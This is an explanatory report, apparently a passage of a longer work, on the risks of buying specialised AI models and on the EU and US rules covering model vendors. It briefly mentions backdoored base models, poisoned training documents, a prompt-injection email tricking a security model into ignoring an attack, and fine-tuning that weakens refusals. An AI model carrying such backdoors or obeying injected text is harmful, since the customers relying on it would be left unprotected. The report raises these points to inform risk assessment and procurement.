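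A serious objection to these measurements is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. For example, two models might each get 99% of easy questions right and 51% of hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each would score 75% overall. Calculated from those scores alone, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong would be 62.5%. The actual share would be 74%, even though neither model's answer to a given question depends on the other's.

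In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two sets of questions, allowing for how hard each question was. Most of the apparent correlation became much weaker, and some of it turned slightly negative. But when they compared only similar models, such as those from OpenAI, their correction treated shared mistakes as a sign that the questions were hard, which hid the models' similarity. They could not determine whether difficulty or similarity explained the mistakes shared by the leading commercial models.

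When a bank's model misses fraud, the best remedy depends on the cause. If the weakness comes from the model's maker, a second model from another maker could catch what the first one misses. If the fraud is hard to see in one customer's payments, another model that reads the same payments will probably miss it too, so the bank would do better to add a different kind of check, such as a search for many unrelated customers paying the same company.

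One well-tested model may also be better than ten weak ones. Suppose 100 new kinds of fraud appear in a year. If each of ten banks has its own detector that misses 5% of them, each bank will miss about five. If they share a model that misses 1%, each will miss one. Criminals can use that one fraud at all ten banks, but the vendor can also fix the model for all ten with one update. Sharing can also help the people whom models judge. Peng and Garg, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that job applicants may do better on average when employers rank them in the same way, because those who get several offers can choose between them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that Peng and Garg also found less even outcomes for higher-risk individuals.

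These experiments all used language models or other general prediction methods. None tested payment models from companies such as Revolut or Mastercard, and it is unknown how often such models would miss the same frauds. This is worth measuring because Mastercard plans to build its model into services for many banks.

### Conflicts of interest

Vendors often evaluate their own models, as CrowdStrike did with SafeMind, and outside analysts can have conflicts of interest too. Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, calls CrowdStrike's decision to build its own models "defensible" because the company has unusual data. Futurum discloses that it does or has done business with many technology companies, including some mentioned in the article.

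Using another model as the examiner does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Models less accurate than the examiner got marks that were too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the examiner's. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same company as the examiner. A vendor that builds on Qwen and uses another Qwen model to mark the results may therefore get an inflated score without intending to. Checking a sample of the marks against human judgements would reveal this.

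Eli Lilly's conflict is different because it may compete with the companies that use its models. Drug Discovery News points out that TuneLab could become a standard way to assess early drug candidates, which would give Lilly quiet influence over what other companies develop. TuneLab also belongs to a wider Lilly programme that offers investment, laboratory space and help with drug development, so Lilly could be a start-up's investor, landlord and model supplier and later compete with it.

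Such a start-up would find it hard to detect a biased or merely inaccurate model. A laboratory test will probably expose the mistake if TuneLab wrongly predicts that a molecule is safe, but if it wrongly predicts that a molecule is toxic, the start-up may never make the molecule and so never discover the error. A company can check for such errors by making and testing a few molecules that the model rejected. Ten or twenty a year might be enough to show whether the model is rejecting good candidates at a high rate.

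Lilly also has good reason to supply accurate models, because it wants other companies to keep contributing training updates and they would leave if the predictions were poor. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the models, but it doesn't show that Lilly has misused them.

### Depending on the maker of the base model

A vendor that starts from an open-weight model inherits terms and training data that it did not choose. For example, gpt-oss-120b comes with the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification, while DBRX comes with Databricks' own licence and a separate acceptable use policy. A customer that builds a product on a vendor's model may need to comply with both the vendor's terms and those of the original developer.

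The maker of an open-weight model may not disclose its training data, in which case neither the vendor nor its customers can tell whether the data included copyrighted books, test questions or [poisoned documents](#). It can also be unclear whether two models are related. On one set of questions, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related.

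Product names can also hide the base model. The name "ServiceNow Large Language Model v2.0" doesn't indicate that OpenAI made the model, although ServiceNow states this plainly in its documentation. In *Need model information* (2026), a post on ServiceNow's forum, a user was looking for a page that used to list the base model behind each feature.

This matters particularly for Chinese base models, which Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Cursor all use. According to an interview summary by TBPN Digest (2025), Ghodsi said that many American start-ups turn Chinese open models into American-branded products and rarely discuss it. He gave no figures there, and his company, Databricks, competes for some of the same customers, so the claim is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

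A bank or public agency considering a Chinese model may have rules about where its suppliers come from and may worry about political bias. It also cannot rule out a hidden backdoor by ordinary testing. A vendor can avoid sending data to China by running the model on its own servers, and Thomson Reuters showed that a vendor can change a model's political answers at little cost. The backdoor risk applies to a base model from any country if outsiders cannot examine how its maker trained it. Customers can weigh these concerns only if the vendor names the base model.

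Vendors that rent a commercial model have a more immediate problem, because its maker can withdraw it. Duke University's *Action Required* (2026) told staff and students to update any application that used one of several GPT-5-series models before the models' planned retirements in July and August. *Community LLM Models Deprecation*, from the automation company UiPath, gave users of the company's free Community service until August 31, 2026 to move their AI agents to other models and redeploy them, or the agents could fail. UiPath also warns that its retirement dates may differ from those of the model's maker, so customers have to track both sets of dates.

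Some suppliers redirect requests to a newer model instead of letting them fail. From March 26 to June 7, 2026, Databricks sent requests for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June, ServiceNow redirected requests for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to a later version of Sonnet and told customers they did not need to do anything. A hospital or bank that had approved the older model would then be using one it had not tested. ServiceNow also warned that some customers' requests might go to outside models those customers had not chosen, and that tasks would fail if those models were unavailable.

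A company that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps its copy even if the maker suddenly withdraws the model, but it must run and secure that copy itself.

### What a buyer can demand

A buyer can reduce many of these risks in the contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

**Provenance records** should list the exact base model and version, its licence, the sources of any further training data, and every company that changed the parameters. ServiceNow already gives much of this information in its description of its v2.0 model, including that it did no fine-tuning. The vendor should update the records with each new version, because the base model may change while the product name stays the same.

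**Independent tests** on the buyer's own past cases are useful after the purchase too, because the buyer can repeat them whenever the model changes. The buyer should compare individual answers as well as the overall score. If a new version raises the score on 1,000 cases from 90% to 92%, it may have corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 60 and made 40 new ones, possibly all involving the same type of customer.

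**Version pinning** keeps a buyer on one version until the buyer agrees to move. The agreement should cover settings as well as parameters. In June 2026, ServiceNow changed how much reasoning GPT-5 Mini does by default without changing the model's name, and advised customers to retest their work. Databricks shows the date of an updated model in each response, so customers can record it and detect changes. When ServiceNow added new commercial models in May 2026, it did not move customers automatically, and Snyder explained how to test custom skills before switching. This is better than the October 2025 upgrade, which customers could not reverse.

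Pinning a model to one version has a drawback in security and fraud detection, where an old model may miss new attacks. A buyer could pin the main model but accept frequent updates to a separate list of known threats, provided the vendor releases those updates in stages.

**Rollback** lets the buyer return to the previous version if the new one performs badly. The vendor has to keep the old version available for a stated period, and both sides should practise the switch. Withdrawing a bad update may not be enough, as the 2024 outage showed. A buyer also needs a way to restore machines that can no longer connect to the vendor, and a manual procedure to use in the meantime.

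**Incident notice** terms should define what counts as an incident and how quickly the vendor must report it. A leak of training data clearly counts, and a sharp fall in detection or the discovery of tampered training documents should too. When one customer reports a fault, the vendor should have to tell all the others, since they probably have it too.

**Exit terms** should give the buyer enough time to replace the model. Three months' notice is too short for a bank that needs nine months to test and approve a new credit model. Databricks gives six months to customers who reserve capacity. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for August 2026* describes a more gradual process, in which existing users keep a model until its final retirement date but new users cannot start using it. The buyer should also be able to take its prompts, test cases and fine-tuning examples with it. For an essential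 system, it could ask for the right to run the last version itself if the vendor discontinues the model or goes out of business.

A large bank may get most of these terms, while a small clinic will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The clinic can still save its own test cases, record which model version it uses, and keep a second model ready. An open-weight model is a useful backup even if it is somewhat less accurate, because no supplier can switch it off.

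## Which laws and supervisors apply to a company that supplies a model?

No single law or supervisor covers everything a model vendor does. In the European Union, the AI Act applies across all fields, while other laws deal with dangerous products and insecure software. Bank and drug regulators mostly supervise the vendor's customers, who then ask the vendor for information. The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so customers' requests matter more there.

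### Providers, deployers and modifiers

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product that contains one or more models. A company is the provider of a model or system if it develops it, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If a law firm in Paris used CoCounsel, for example, Thomson Reuters would be the system's provider and the firm would be the deployer. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they supply the EU market.

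General-purpose models have their own rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. For ordinary large language models, the Commission estimates the total as

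C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

By this formula, training BloombergGPT took 6 × 50 billion × 569 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. Revolut's PRAGMA and Eli Lilly's property predictors do not generate language, so they would normally fall outside these rules regardless of how much computing was used to train them. A language model can also fall outside them if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

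Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Stricter duties, including risk assessments and incident reports, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

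### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission considers the company a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

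Suppose a company takes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on 5 billion more:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- Added training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Added share: (2.4 × 10²⁰) ÷ (7.2 × 10²³) ≈ 0.03%

Both lines use the same number of parameters, so the share is the new tokens divided by the old ones. To reach a third, the company would need 5 trillion new tokens, a thousand times as many.

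These figures almost exactly match those for Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. Kassianik and colleagues collected 5.1 billion tokens of security text and set aside 1% for testing, leaving about 5.05 billion for training. Meta trained the base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on about 15 trillion tokens. Kassianik and colleagues do not say how many passes they made through the security text, but even ten would bring the added share to only about 0.3%.

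If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. Foundation-Sec used less than 1% of the lower threshold.

For larger projects, the answer can depend on which test applies. Continued pretraining took about 36,000 GPU-hours of Thomson Reuters' final run. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a processor that can do 989 trillion operations a second, running at half capacity. At that rate, Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice the lower fixed threshold. It would exceed the main test's limit, a third of the original model's training compute, only if Alibaba had trained Qwen with less than about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is very unlikely for a model of that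 size. The estimate is rough, because Thomson Reuters' processors may have been slower or less busy. Still, a modifier could take on extra duties just because the maker of its base model published too little information.

### Who answers for the changed model

Under this rule, Cisco is not the provider of a general-purpose model. Meta remains responsible for Llama 3.1 and has until August 2, 2027 to comply, because it released the model before the rules took effect in August 2025. But Meta did not choose Cisco's security text and has no duty to document it. The rules for general-purpose models therefore do not require anyone to publish a summary of those 5 billion tokens. The law firm Orrick warns in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply.

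A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, but if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the stricter duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most companies can build on existing models without much paperwork.

A vendor may also get less information from the maker of its base model if that model is open-source. The Act exempts makers of such models from most documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 probably does not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and the Commission gives limits of this kind as an example of disqualifying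 terms.

The computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed, since even the small fine-tuning runs described earlier could weaken refusals or cause broad misalignment. The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only a guide and that a significant change in systemic risk also counts. That would probably not cover a small medical model that has become willing to explain poisoning, because systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models.

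The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other duties depend on how a company supplies or uses the model, regardless of how much computing it added. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains one that affects many vendors. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificially generated, in a form that software can read. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Cisco would not have this duty merely for publishing a model's parameters, but it could if it supplied a security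 assistant that used the model to write reports.

### When a supplier takes on high-risk duties

The AI Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The same transaction model could therefore be part of a high-risk system when a bank uses it to predict loan defaults, but not when the bank uses it to spot stolen cards.

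The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. It must also test the system for accuracy and security, and register it in an EU database. The provider does the required assessment itself. The bank that uses the system must monitor it, assign trained staff to oversee it and tell applicants about it.

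These duties can move from one company to another. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's copy of the relevant rule, gives three ways in which a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not originally supply. The company can put its own name on the system, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Applied to credit scoring, the rules work like this:

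| Situation | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| A vendor sells a credit-scoring system under its own name | The vendor |
| A bank puts its own name on that system | The bank, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| A bank substantially modifies the system | The bank |
| A bank uses a general AI assistant to score loan applicants | The bank |
| A lender builds a scoring system around a vendor's model | The lender |

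In the middle three cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a statement would have to meet the requirements without the vendor's documents.

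In the last case, the lender and the model vendor must agree in writing what information and access the vendor will supply. The Act exempts free, open-source tools from this requirement, but not general-purpose models.

The hardest question is what counts as a substantial modification, which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. Using it to judge existing employees for promotion, with new kinds of data and video analysis, would probably count. It is less clear whether retraining it every year on recent applications would, even though this might change how the system treats different groups. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, the answer depends on whether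 the original assessment allowed for such updates.

A vendor therefore has a reason to plan for many kinds of update in its first assessment. But an update can cause trouble even if it stays within the plan. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into a second system that warns staff when patients are getting worse. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores, the second system may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. The Act's rules on modification apply to one system at a time, so they deal poorly with this kind of failure.

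Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for credit scoring and other uses on the Act's list now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid major design changes.

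Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Act Update* that the Commission published draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk. They expect regulators to follow these guidelines even though they are not strictly binding.

### Compensation for damage

The AI Act mostly sets requirements for companies to meet before something goes wrong, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation afterwards. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

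An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Proving the defect and its effect could be very difficult if outsiders cannot see how the model works. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

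The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim. A patient who received the wrong dose because of a faulty medical system might get compensation, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a credit model would not, because that harm is purely financial. A company could not use the directive to recover the cost of an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused in 2024, and would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

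Both the maker of a product and the maker of a faulty component can be liable, so a patient might be able to sue both the company that sold the hospital its software and the vendor of the model inside it. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the modified product. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it affects the product's purpose or risks. The directive has no counterpart to the one-third rule, so even a small amount of training could be enough.

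Vendors cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. They also remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product through updates, including defects caused by a failure to supply security updates needed to keep it safe. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But a vendor that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's faults, which is another reason to test a base model carefully.

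### The Cyber Resilience Act and security products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to design these products securely, keep a list of each product's software components, and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. That is much longer than Databricks supported DBRX, but a vendor could meet the requirement by replacing the model while continuing to support the product that contains it.

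One part of the law has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

The law covers a model inside installed software, such as CrowdStrike's sensor, as part of the product. It also covers a cloud service that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs in order to work. It generally does not cover a separate online service. Whether it covers a file of model parameters is less clear, because it defines software as computer code. How the law will treat weaknesses such as prompt injection is also uncertain. If an email can trick a security model into ignoring an attack, this looks like a vulnerability, but the vendor may be unable to fix it with an ordinary patch.

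A company generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to sell a security model in the EU or the United States. The Cyber Resilience Act will bring the EU closer to an approval system for some products. Makers of antivirus software will be able to assess their own products if they fully follow recognised EU standards, but makers of firewalls and intrusion-detection systems will need an outside assessment or certificate. These checks will cover the product's own security, not how well it detects attacks.

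The EU's AI Act adds little for cybersecurity models. It classes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network, as high-risk, but its introduction excludes components meant only for cybersecurity. Government customers can set their own conditions, and US federal agencies normally require security authorisation for the cloud services they use. Selling an offensive cybersecurity model abroad could also require an export licence, because the United States and the EU both control exports of some hacking tools.

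### Models that banks buy

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' models for fifteen years. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent experts challenge them, and check that bought models worked as well as those built in-house. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks' suppliers also relied heavily on it.

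On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps many of the same ideas but is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of its models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The regulators also withdrew separate guidance on credit-scoring models and on models for detecting money laundering.

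The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI. PRAGMA, which fills in gaps and produces risk estimates, would probably be covered if a US bank used it. Nubank's nuFormer is harder to place because the guidance doesn't define generative AI, and the model learns by predicting the next token, as a text generator does, but the bank uses it to estimate default risk. It would make more sense to classify such a model by its use, since a wrong default estimate does the same harm however the model learned to make it.

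Banks must still manage the risks of the models the guidance excludes, but they have less advice on how to do it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

If the guidance covers a bought model, the bank should understand its design, training data and performance, and compare its predictions with what actually happens. Suppose a model gives 2,000 borrowers an average default risk of 5%. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, though chance would typically change that number by about 10. If 140 borrowers defaulted, the model almost certainly underestimated the risk, unless something like a recession hit many borrowers at once.

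The regulators acknowledge that a vendor might not reveal its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to apply the same principles. A bank that customises the model should also document and justify the changes. The regulators ask banks to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. These risks would include some of the shared errors described in the previous section, but only within one bank, because a bank cannot see whether its competitors' models would fail at the same time.

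The vendor has few direct duties under this guidance, although US regulators can examine some companies that provide services to banks. Binding legal requirements still apply, including the duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

The EU supervises technology suppliers more directly. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain contract terms when banks, insurers and other financial companies buy digital services. For important functions, these include the right to inspect the supplier, help after incidents, and enough time to move to another supplier. A small bank that could not negotiate such terms on its own can therefore cite the law when it asks for them.

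European financial supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical if many institutions depend on it and would find it hard to replace. A supervisor can then inspect the company, recommend changes and, if it does not cooperate, impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion, this would be at most €100,000 a day. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Most specialised model vendors are too small to be designated, but many run their models on cloud services from companies on the list.

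### Models that support a new medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for one particular purpose. The FDA does not approve models for general use in drug development. The guidance's main example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants to use a model to decide who can go home.

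1. Define the question. Here it is which participants have a low enough risk to leave.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and any other evidence that will inform the decision. In this case, the model predicts risk from participants' characteristics and laboratory results, and the decision depends on it alone.
3. Assess the risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could do. Both are high here, so the overall risk is high.
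4. Plan how to show that the model is credible. The plan describes the model, its training data and how the company will test it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, or change how it will use it.

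The FDA's example stops at the third step, but the later steps could be demanding. If none of 300 participants whom the model rated as low-risk had the reaction, the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb used earlier. That may be too high for a reaction that could kill someone at home.

Extra checks can lower the risk. In the FDA's second example, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could have serious consequences, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. The model therefore has little influence on its own, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

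The company that submits the evidence has to answer the FDA's questions, so it may need details from the vendor about the model's design and data. Federated learning could make those details harder to get, because no member can see the others' data. Before designing a trial that relies on the model, a buyer should find out what the vendor will disclose.

The framework does not bind companies or the FDA. *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), by the software company IntuitionLabs, still described it as a draft in October 2026. The FDA has considerable experience with AI, having received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and January 2025.

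The framework also excludes drug discovery because, as pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* explains, this work comes well before any regulatory decision. Most uses of Lilly's TuneLab therefore fall outside it. The exclusion is reasonable for patients' safety, since a dangerous molecule still has to get through laboratory tests and clinical trials. The framework could apply later if a company used a similar model's toxicity prediction to justify fewer animal studies.

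A model that helps diagnose or treat patients may itself be a medical device, depending on its intended use. If it is, separate FDA rules apply, and some devices need the agency's authorisation before sale.

### Are the duties too heavy or too light?

Schnurr worries that regulators could set the threshold for a change of purpose too low. A company might give all its employees a general AI assistant, which someone in the personnel department then uses to summarise CVs. If that made the company the provider of a high-risk hiring system, thousands of ordinary businesses could face duties meant for software developers. The same problem could arise if a loan officer asked an assistant to summarise an applicant's bank statements, but not to make a credit decision. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which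 would benefit from lighter duties, but the concern is fair.

When the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, it said its consultations had revealed problems that could prevent important parts of the law from working properly. Companies cannot easily follow detailed rules before the technical standards and guidance exist.

More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, arguing that it would weaken people's rights. The delay gives some support to this view, because banks have 16 months longer than originally planned to use new credit models in the EU without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Data-protection and consumer-credit laws still apply. In the United States, the new bank guidance barely covers generative AI, and the FDA's framework remains voluntary.

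The two sides are partly discussing different rules. Schnurr's objection is strongest for companies that only use a general assistant, while the case for stronger duties is strongest for vendors that retrain a model and sell it. The one-third rule exempts nearly all of these vendors from documenting what they changed. A lighter rule could close much of that gap by requiring every commercial vendor to name its base model, summarise the data it added, and publish the results of the same safety tests before and after training. A careful vendor already has most of this information, and complying would cost very little compared with training the model.
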